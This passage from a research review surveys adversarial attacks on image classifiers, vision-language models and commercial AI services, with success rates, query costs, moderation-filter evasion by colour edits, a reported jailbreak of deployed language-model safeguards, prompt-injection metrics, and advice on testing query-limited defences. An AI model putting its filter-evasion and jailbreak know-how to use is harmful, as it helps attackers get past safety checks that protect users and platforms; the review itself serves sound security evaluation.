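Most recent tests on commercial systems target vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack meant to make such models describe one picture as if it were another. The attack uses five open models as surrogates, including three versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to text. It changes colour values by up to 16 levels out of 255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 bound. It also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the result depends less on how any one model processes pictures.

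For each of 1,000 pairs of pictures, the commercial model described both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

| Target | MPCAttack, the best earlier attack on average | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
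| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new attack's success rate averaged 75.0% on the first six models and 66.7% on the other five, which the team tested in August 2026. Cleaning up the pictures before passing them to the model helped somewhat. On a smaller sample from the first six models, six such methods reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%, and the most effective one reduced it to 58.7%.

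These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. M-Attack, introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), had a reported success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o. When *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) required a similarity of 0.9, M-Attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the same model, and the paper's own attack succeeded 11.2% of the time. Attackers can often make a model name the wrong main subject, but they rarely get it to produce a description that closely matches the one they want.

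Some attacks compute a single perturbation that works on many pictures. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted success rates of 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o, using one CLIP model as the surrogate. A competing paper, *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), reran that attack on GPT-4o and got 15.0%. Differences between the two papers' tests and the settings used in the rerun may both have contributed to the gap. The second paper's own attack reached 61.7% on pictures not used to compute the perturbation.

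Fewer of the recent tests are untargeted. In one of them, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions, then asked models whether the two matched. Small GPT-5 models resisted this attack better than small GPT-4.1 models.

### Text prompts and forbidden answers

Transfer is less predictable when the attacker wants a language model to give an answer it should refuse. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised text prompts against two open vision-language models at a time, then tested them without images on 14 others. A single prompt's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and tended to be higher if the target used a language model from the same family.

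Images have transferred between models less well than text. Two earlier studies found that images optimised to overcome refusals didn't transfer between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because an image acts less like ordinary input and more like a direct change to the model's internal representation. Two models can compute the same answers from differently arranged internal numbers, so a change that works on one may not work on the other. If the arrangements differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the transferred effect averages zero and is typically about 1/√H of the original in size, or 1.6% for H = 4,096.

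In their experiments, pictures could also transfer when the models' representations were similar enough. This may be why Jia and colleagues succeeded. They only had to change what a picture appeared to show, and image encoders trained on similar data may represent that similarly.

### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for an attacker who uses public models and can't train a surrogate or send many queries. The defender computes adversarial examples on a few public models in advance, then trains the new model to classify both these and the unchanged pictures correctly. For CIFAR-10, they chose four public models: one trained normally, one trained adversarially under the ℓ∞ norm, one trained adversarially under the ℓ2 norm, and one trained on corrupted pictures.

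Each cell gives accuracy on unchanged pictures, then under the strongest of the 264 transfer attacks.

| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarially trained | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef protects only against the attacks it was built for. A white-box attacker reduces its accuracy to 0%, and 1,000 Square Attack queries reduce it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding input noise of σ = 0.02 raises its accuracy against Square Attack to 79.8%, compared with 66.2% for an undefended classifier with the same noise. But the noise also lowers PubDef's accuracy on unchanged pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%, and the Square Attack test didn't include an attacker who averages the noise away.

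Sitawarin and colleagues also argue for combining PubDef with stateful defences, though the only combination they tested was PubDef with noise. The two should complement each other, because a stateful defence can't detect a single transferred image and PubDef can't withstand a long search. Hybrid attacks could still evade both, since some finish in three queries, possibly before a stateful defence detects them. PubDef might make a surrogate's gradients less useful to a hybrid attack, but the query-based attacks it was tested against didn't use surrogates.

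### Surrogates the defender did not foresee

PubDef works well against new surrogates that resemble those it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the strongest of all 264 attacks. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%.

An unfamiliar kind of surrogate lowers accuracy much more. When Sitawarin and colleagues left out the model trained on corrupted pictures, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9%, and leaving out the ℓ2 model reduced it to 60.1%. Both are below the 68.8% of ordinary adversarial training. Leaving out either of the other two models lowered accuracy by only five to eight points.

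A well-funded attacker can also train a private surrogate, perhaps using the target's own replies as labels, and Sitawarin and colleagues accept that this might defeat PubDef. *TransferBreaker* (2026) shows how much a better surrogate can matter in speech recognition. When the attacker used the public model that the target was built from, a model with the paper's defence got 27.8% of words wrong, compared with 42.8% for one with standard adversarial training. When the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defence on public data, the error rates were 43.1% and 45.0%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

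The best surrogate also depends on whether the target has a defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that, on average, defended surrogates worked better against defended targets and undefended surrogates worked better against undefended targets. A company that tests its defended model with undefended surrogates may therefore overestimate the model's robustness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly warns that a low transfer rate may mean only that the tester chose a surrogate unlike the target.

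## Measured query costs against commercial services

Most query counts come from attacks on classifiers that researchers ran on their own machines. Fewer studies have attacked commercial services, and many of those tried only a few images. In the studies where the cost can be calculated, one altered image cost from less than a cent to about $26.

### Early attacks

The first of these attacks are now mainly of historical interest. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and each service automatically trained a classifier on it. The attacked models were therefore in the researchers' own accounts, not products the companies had built for customers. The researchers trained surrogates on the labels alone, ignoring the probabilities Amazon also returned. MetaMind's classifier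 got up to 84.24% of the altered digits wrong, and 78.72% when the attack started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 queries in all. The alterations could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The researchers told all three companies about the attacks.

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures customers send. It returned up to ten labels, with scores that didn't add up to one. The attackers started with a photograph of a dog and gradually turned it into a picture of two skiers while keeping the label "dog". No colour value in the final image differed from the original skiing picture by more than 10% of its range. The service gave "dog" a score of 91%, though it also returned "snow" and "winter". Ilyas and colleagues showed only this one picture and gave no query count for it. Juuti,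 Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, estimated that it took about 20,000 queries, which would cost $26 at 2019 prices. They repeated the task using gradients from public surrogate models and needed only about 500 queries, at a cost of $0.60.

The attack in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) needed about 5,000 queries to make Clarifai's food detector return "apple" with 90% confidence, which cost $6 at Clarifai's price of $1.20 per 1,000 queries. It also made Baidu's animal detector return "purple heron" after 3,900 queries, but with a score of only 0.04. The attack starts from a plain grey picture, and Juuti and colleagues note that people can't recognise anything in the resulting images.

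Simple obstacles sometimes slowed researchers down. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018) describes transfer attacks on three face-recognition services. The researchers used scripts to upload pictures to two of them, but had to upload pictures to Face++ by hand because it required a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated users).

### Face recognition and image labelling from 2019 to 2024

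Several studies of face recognition measured how small the attacker could make the change to an image, rather than how often the attack succeeded. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) tested Tencent's service, which compared two faces and returned a similarity score. The goal was to make the service match ten pairs of different people, with up to 10,000 queries per pair. A label-only version of NES did not succeed within that limit.

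*QEBA* (2020) shows why the size of the change to a picture matters. The attacks it tests on Face++ and Microsoft's Azure always produce a wrong answer, because they start from a picture that already produces one. But after more than 6,000 queries to Face++, the picture HopSkipJump produced still had two pairs of eyes, one from each person. QEBA, which searches only smoother patterns, made smaller changes with fewer queries.

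*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) tested only 50 pictures on Google Cloud Vision because Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. It also lowered its limit from 10,000 queries per picture to 2,000, which capped the bill at $150. Attacks that don't search through repeated queries can be tested affordably on larger samples, such as the 1,000 pairs of faces that *ReFace* (2022) used to test Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

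By 2022, surrogates had made it possible to change Google's labels with very few queries. Cai and colleagues changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures with an average of 2.9 queries each, altering colour values by at most 12 levels. *PuriDefense* (2024) reports that the old Boundary Attack, which uses no surrogate, still fooled Google's service with an almost invisible change, but the paper shows only one picture.

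### Moderation services in 2026

In the largest of these studies, *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, which screen pictures for pornography, violence and similar content. OpenAI and Amazon returned confidence scores, and Google returned a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers applied ordinary edits to pictures that a service had flagged, rather than searching for adversarial examples, and checked whether the service still flagged them. The table shows how often it didn't, using a sample of 1,000 pornographic pictures.

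| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Removing the colours | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapping the colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

These edits go far beyond any usual perturbation bound, but people can still tell what the picture shows, which may be all the attacker needs. An attacker who doesn't mind which pictures get through would draw about 1.3 flags per success against Amazon's filter by inverting colours, 11 against OpenAI's and 15 against Google's. On a platform that closes accounts after seven flags, the attacker would get five pictures past Amazon's filter with one account, but would use up two accounts to get one picture past Google's.

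*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attacker who saw only whether inputs were blocked could defeat language-model safeguards deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper says the attack involved many flagged queries on accounts exempt from bans, and that both companies have since added countermeasures.

### The price of one altered picture

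| Service | Replies used | Queries | Cost | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, digit classifier, 2017 | Labels | 800 for all pictures | Not given | 96.19% | *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* |
| Google Cloud Vision, 2018 | Top labels and scores | About 20,000 (estimate) | $26 (estimate) | One picture, chosen label | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Clarifai, 2018 | Top labels and scores | About 5,000 | $6 | One picture, chosen label | Du and colleagues |
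| Google Cloud Vision, 2019 | Top labels and scores | About 500 | $0.60 | One picture, chosen label | Juuti and colleagues |
| Google Cloud Vision, 2022 | Top labels and scores | 2.9 | $0.004 | 91%, any other label | Cai and colleagues |
| Amazon moderation, 2026 | None needed | 1 | Not given | 43.97% | Alecci and colleagues |

The 2022 cost uses Google's 2020 price. Attacks on Google Cloud Vision became about 6,000 times cheaper in four years, partly because the goal became easier. Google often returns several labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "skiing" and "ski" for the image of skiers, so an attack that only has to change the top label may succeed without making the service's answer wrong.

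### Why laboratory counts mislead

In laboratory tests against three ImageNet classifiers, Juuti and colleagues' surrogate method took a median of 8 to 11 queries per successful attack, at a bound of 0.05. Against Google's commercial image classifier, it took about 500 queries at a looser bound of 0.10. There they had to query every intermediate picture, which takes at least 40 queries by itself, and their surrogates had learned different labels from Google's.

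A service may also change a picture before classifying it. If it halves the picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, random noise that differs from pixel to pixel loses half its strength, while a blocky pattern loses almost none. Rounding to whole colour levels would erase ZOO's test changes and about 95% of the tiny changes that NES uses to estimate gradients. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports that RayS failed on Tencent's detector of faked faces because the attack's first step made the picture so dark that the service couldn't find a face.

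Targeted attacks are harder when a service doesn't return a score for every label. Suya and colleagues note that Google chooses from tens of thousands of labels and that Clarifai returns scores for at most 200. If the target label isn't among those returned, the attacker has no score to guide the search. In Suya and colleagues' comparison of targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, attacks with access to every score nearly always succeeded, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time.

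The service can also change during a study. In January 2019, Juuti and colleagues needed about 400 queries to fool Google at a bound of 0.05. By May they needed about 500 even with the bound doubled to 0.1, and the skiing picture from 2018 no longer worked. They attribute this to Google's continuing development of the service, not to a response to the attack. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) dropped two Grok models from the later experiments in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* because xAI had retired them in May and silently redirected requests to other models.

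Small samples add more uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on all ten pictures in a test, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Cai and colleagues reported 91 successes out of 100, which puts the likely range at about 84% to 95%.

Laboratory query counts can also be too high. Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with four surrogates, which cut its average from 2,317 queries to 117 without lowering its success rate. Another attack, based on transfer, rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when they ran it longer on their own machine, which takes time but no queries. But they warn that most tests use easy settings. When they halved the perturbation bound to 8/255, some transfer attacks that usually succeed almost every time fell below 60%.

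### What a million queries costs

Image services charge by the picture. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports prices per 1,000 queries of $0.17 at Baidu, $1 at Azure and $1.50 at Google. The researchers paid nothing because they stayed within the free allowances. In laboratory tests, ADBA used about 756 queries per adversarial example, which would cost about $1.13 at Google's price.

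Providers of language models charge by the token, so the price of a query depends on its length and the model. Fairoze and colleagues studied a different attack, which recovers a secret number from a model's answers to harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers. They recorded the tokens used and applied list prices from 4 August 2026. The last column multiplies their figures by 100.

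| Model | 10,000 short queries | One million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $3.47 | $347 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $7.26 | $726 |
| GPT-5.4 | $63.02 | $6,302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $80.13 | $8,013 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $134.20 | $13,420 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $522.70 | $52,270 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro costs the most because Google also charges for its reasoning, which used about eight times as many tokens as the visible answers. Longer tasks cost more on every model. For an eight-digit secret, a query to Claude Opus 4.6 cost 4.5 cents instead of 1.3. All these prices per query are far higher than in the attack on ada's last layer, where up to 20 million queries cost $4.

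A million queries to an expensive model is therefore a serious expense for one person, though not for a company. Many individuals could afford a million queries to a cheap model or an image service. OpenAI's moderation service is free, so the main limit is speed. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists a limit of 25 queries a second, which allows a million in about 11 hours. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives Azure's limits for face recognition. A million queries would take 28 hours at the default paid rate of ten a second, or 35 days at the free rate of 20 a minute.

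### Success by number of attempts

Developers of language models have begun to report attackers' success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because a defender can't tell from a single rate how much retrying helps an attacker. They do this, for example, in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

If each attempt on a target succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The published figure is the average of this probability over all targets. Very different systems can have the same success rate on the first attempt.

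| How often attempts succeed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time on every target | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% of the time on half the targets, never on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Always on one target in 20, never on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Real attempts on the same target are rarely independent. Juuti and colleagues computed adversarial examples on ten surrogates and tried them on Inception-v3. One attempt per picture succeeded 12% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, 20 attempts would have succeeded on 92% of the pictures, but up to 1,000 attempts succeeded on only 26%. Using surrogates in several ways raised the success rate to 74%, with an average of 107 queries per success. Adding a search that estimates gradients from the target's replies raised it to 94%, but the average grew to more than 13,000 queries. At Google's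 2020 price, the average cost per success increased from 16 cents to about $20.

The curve also shows how much protection an account ban gives. If a service closes an account after seven failed attempts, an attacker with one account succeeds on 30% of targets in the first row of the table, 26% in the second and 5% in the third. With 15 accounts, the attacker gets 105 attempts, and the success rates are over 99%, 50% and 5%. An attacker who learns from each reply may do better than these figures.

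## How to test a defence that relies on a query limit

A company that calls its classifier "robust up to 10,000 queries" is claiming that no attacker can succeed within that limit. For realistic classifiers, existing proofs show only that an attacker needs at least a handful of queries, so in practice the evidence for the claim is a list of failed attacks. The value of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to make the attacks succeed.

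*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for example, describes a defence that multiplies a classifier's logits by a random factor m before returning them. The tests allow 10,000 queries, which can all be about the same input, and assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not the value of m. These assumptions are clearer than those behind many such claims, but the attacker may not need m. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "ship" are 6.0, 4.1 and 1.0. With m = 2, the service returns 12.0, 8.2 and 2.0, so the margin between the top two doubles from 1.9 to 3.8, but it is still 38% of the gap between the highest and lowest logits. That percentage is the same whatever m is, and it reaches zero exactly when the margin does. If one factor applies to all the logits in a reply, an attacker can therefore search for pictures that lower the percentage. Tests that use only attacks on the raw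 margin wouldn't reveal this weakness.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking stops gradient-based attacks by leaving the attacker without a useful gradient, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

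One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of yes-or-no answers to questions such as "is it above 0.3?". A tiny change to the colour usually changes none of the answers, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues classified the picture as usual but computed the gradient as if each answer changed gradually. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 50% the defence's designers had reported.

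They also listed five signs of gradient masking. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, which have strictly more information. Other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as free of gradient masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that such a defence may still mask gradients, because the list doesn't cover every case.

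Defences can mislead query-based attacks in a similar way, as AAA does by reversing the apparent direction of the margin. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends trying several different kinds of attack and then adapting them to the defence. An adaptive tester works out why an existing attack fails and changes the attack to get around the cause. Running the attack with its usual settings shows little, because the attack's designers chose those settings for other defences.

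Developers of language-model defences have repeated the same mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks and got success rates above 90% for most of them, although developers had originally reported rates near zero for most. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

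These results don't show how many of the defences would survive a limit of 1,000 queries. The researchers allowed attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. But the results do show that a near-zero success rate for older attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

### The case against counting a limit as robustness

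Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't make a model more robust if it only makes adversarial examples slower to find. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a classifier with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 Square Attack queries, while the best model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% under white-box attack. But AAA only edits the scores of an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy an attacker with the weights can reduce to about zero. A tester should therefore also report white-box accuracy, to show how accurate the model is if the query limit fails.

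The limit also depends on keeping the weights secret. Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the attacker knows how a system works and lacks only a key. According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, a good secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. The company can replace the secret number in Blacklight's hashes at any time. A model's weights are harder to replace because retraining is expensive and old adversarial examples may still work on the new model. Attackers can also sometimes extract weights through queries, as the attacks on small networks showed.

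Weights can leak without any queries. In November 2026, the American start-up Fireworks AI confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險*. In its first statement, a month earlier, the company had said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. Incomplete weights may not be enough to compute gradients, but they could help an attacker build a surrogate.

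Other developers publish their weights on purpose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how China has embraced such models. If a company builds its classifier on an open-weight model, attackers have a close surrogate from the start.

Better algorithms can also make a query limit obsolete. In seven years, label-only attacks on ImageNet went from needing over a million queries to needing a few hundred. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. Language models have improved a lot since then, so future attacks may take much less human work to develop.

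### One perturbation for many pictures

A limit per picture also assumes that the attacker has to start again with each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that fools the classifier when added to most pictures. The attacker looks for the δ within the perturbation bound that maximises the average loss

(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

over N pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. The first universal perturbations required gradients. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that about 2,000 pictures were enough to compute one that fooled a network at least half the time.

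*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) found universal perturbations without gradients, using only one query per picture. The attacker draws random 3×3-pixel tiles and repeats each tile across a different batch of pictures. It uses the classifier's scores to find the tiles that raise the average loss most, then draws the next set to resemble them. A tile has only 27 numbers, so this search is much smaller than one over a whole picture.

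After 40,000 queries at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, the resulting pattern fooled a ResNet-50 on 67.45% of new ImageNet pictures that it had previously classified correctly. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the search would cost $60. Using the pattern on N more pictures takes N queries and fools the classifier about 0.6745N times, so the number of queries per success is

(40,000 + N) / 0.6745N.

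Square Attack, which also needs scores, averaged 73 queries per picture on a ResNet-50 at the same bound.

| Pictures the attacker wants to alter | Queries per success, universal perturbation | Queries per success, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59,300 | 73 |
| 100 | 595 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 73 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 73 |

The universal perturbation starts to need fewer queries at about 830 pictures. It would also get past a limit as low as two queries per picture, though a total limit of 10,000 queries would stop this search. A detector that looks for near-duplicates would have little to match, because every query shows a different picture.

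This attack requires 40,000 suitable pictures, and a pattern that works on two thirds of pictures may fail on the one the attacker cares about. The attack fooled Inception-v3 only 21.95% of the time, or 45.77% with two queries per picture. Making ResNet-50 return one particular label took 40 million queries, which would cost $60,000 at Google's price, and succeeded only 20.57% of the time. Willmott and colleagues consider this impractical.

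An attacker can find universal perturbations even when the model's scores are hidden. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) found some using only the model's labels, but left reducing the number of queries to later work.

### The case for query limits

Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, but their minimum for a convincing threat model is an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send queries, even without access to the weights. Many commercial services fit this description.

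A limit also gives the company time to respond. At 1,000 queries a day, the search for a universal perturbation takes 40 days from one account, and the company might notice the attack or replace the model in that time. If it does neither, the limit only delays the attacker, who can shorten the delay by using more accounts.

Reusing one perturbation is also risky for the attacker. If the company obtains an altered picture and its original, it can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern, then look for it in other uploads. Square Attack produces a different perturbation for each picture, so finding one doesn't expose the rest.

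### How far the password comparison goes

Other security systems depend on similar limits. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standards for online accounts, require services to limit failed login attempts. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* generally allow at most 100 failures in a row before the service disables that way of logging in. NIST gives the example of a six-digit code, which has a million possible values. An attacker with 100 guesses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it right, and no algorithm can improve those odds if the codes are random.

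Usually nobody knows how few queries the best attack on a classifier needs. A classifier's reply can also tell the attacker where to look next, whereas a wrong guess at a code rules out only that guess. If a login page reported how many digits were correct, an attacker could find a six-digit code in at most 55 attempts by working through the digits one position at a time. Access to a classifier's scores helps an attacker in the same way.

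People often choose predictable passwords, so the number of possible passwords can be misleading too. NIST therefore requires services to reject passwords on a list of common ones, and says the list should be long enough to cover those an attacker is likely to guess before reaching the limit. Training a classifier on known transfer attacks has a similar purpose, but it doesn't measure how many queries the remaining attacks need.

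NIST also requires protection in case the limit fails. Someone who steals a file of stored passwords can test unlimited guesses on their own computer, so services must store passwords in a form that makes each guess slow to check, and should make checking slower as computers improve. An attacker who steals a model's weights can likewise search without queries, but an ordinary classifier has no second barrier to slow the search. Replacing a model is also harder than making customers change stolen passwords.

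Face and fingerprint recognition is a closer comparison, because it too relies on a classifier. NIST requires a system to mistake one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and allows up to 50 failed attempts in a row, or 100 if the system also checks for fakes. If attempts were independent, a stranger who used them all would get in about 0.5% or 1% of the time. But the 1 in 10,000 rate applies to people who aren't trying to imitate anyone, so an attacker could succeed more often. NIST permits biometrics only in combination with a physical device.

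### One defence, several attackers

Because no one knows the minimum number of queries needed to attack a classifier, the result of a test depends heavily on what the tester lets the attacker do. Libon and colleagues demonstrate this with a defence against distillation. They describe an attacker by a query budget Q (the total number of queries), a data budget D (the number of different prompts) and the interface (what customers can send and receive).

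The budgets for pictures and queries need to be separate because attackers can trade one for the other. Square Attack needs many queries about one picture, while Willmott and colleagues' attack needs one query about each of 40,000 pictures.

The defence they tested, antidistillation sampling, leads a language model (the teacher) to favour tokens that should make its replies less useful for training another model (the student). In the original test, the attacker sent each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once and trained the student on the unaltered replies. The student's accuracy fell by about 40%, while the teacher's fell by about 20%.

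Libon and colleagues kept the same problems and used a teacher with seven billion parameters and a student with three billion. They tried the defence at five strengths, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

| What the attacker does | Queries | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the replies as they arrive | 5,231 | At the stronger settings, less accurate than before training |
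| Deletes repeated text first | 5,231 | More accurate than before training at all five settings |
| Also asks again after wrong answers | At least 10,462 | Nearly full recovery at the three weakest settings |
| Also starts every reply with "First" | Up to 20,924 | Nearly full recovery at all five settings |

Full recovery means the student does as well as one trained on replies without the defence. The clean-up in the second row needs no extra queries. For instance, one reply gave a correct solution and then repeated "xD" line after line, and a simple program can remove the repeated lines.

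The last row relies on prefill, which lets customers write the start of the model's reply. Prefilling the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points because it made the teacher's next words more predictable, and the defence changes the teacher's choice most easily when several words are almost equally likely. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the same defence could work much better behind one API than behind another.

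Libon and colleagues also argue that a test should allow the attacker at least as many queries as an honest customer would need. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so such a customer has to ask some questions again. With this query budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

Libon and colleagues tested only one defence on one kind of task and weren't looking for the strongest attack, but ordinary customer behaviour was still enough to reverse the result. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) is broader, testing six attacks that share a query budget. It also trains students on the same protected replies with and without rewriting them first, which separates the effect of rewriting from that of extra queries.

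### What a complete claim states

For white-box defences, Athalye and colleagues recommend claims that give the accuracy, the perturbation bound and norm, and the attacker's access. A defence that relies on a query limit needs to state more. An image service might publish something like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | 85% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and 0% if the weights leak |
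| Access | Labels only, with weights and training data private |
| Way of counting | 1,000 queries per picture and 50,000 in total across linked accounts, including rejected queries |
| Attacks tried | Five query-based attacks adapted to the defence, and two weeks of attempts by outside experts |
| Transfer | 24 public surrogates, one trained on the service's replies, and universal perturbations |
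| False alarms | 0.2% of honest queries rejected, including video frames |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model or API |

Counting queries takes care because researchers define "query" differently. *Adversarial Frontiers* counts each forward and each backward pass through the model. A backward pass computes a gradient, which a black-box attacker can't request. A white-box attack can use one pass of each kind per step, so 1,000 queries counted this way may be only 500 steps.

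A picture should count against the defence if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on half the pictures and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy under attack is 0%, although each attack alone leaves it at 50%. Even if every attack fails on all 100 pictures in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Testing at two and ten times the query limit would show how quickly the protection weakens if an attacker gets more accounts.

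A robustness claim needs an expiry date because nobody can test a defence against attacks that don't exist yet. The claim should end early if a new attack succeeds within the stated query limit, if the weights leak, or if the interface changes, even if the change is as small as letting customers choose the first word of a reply.
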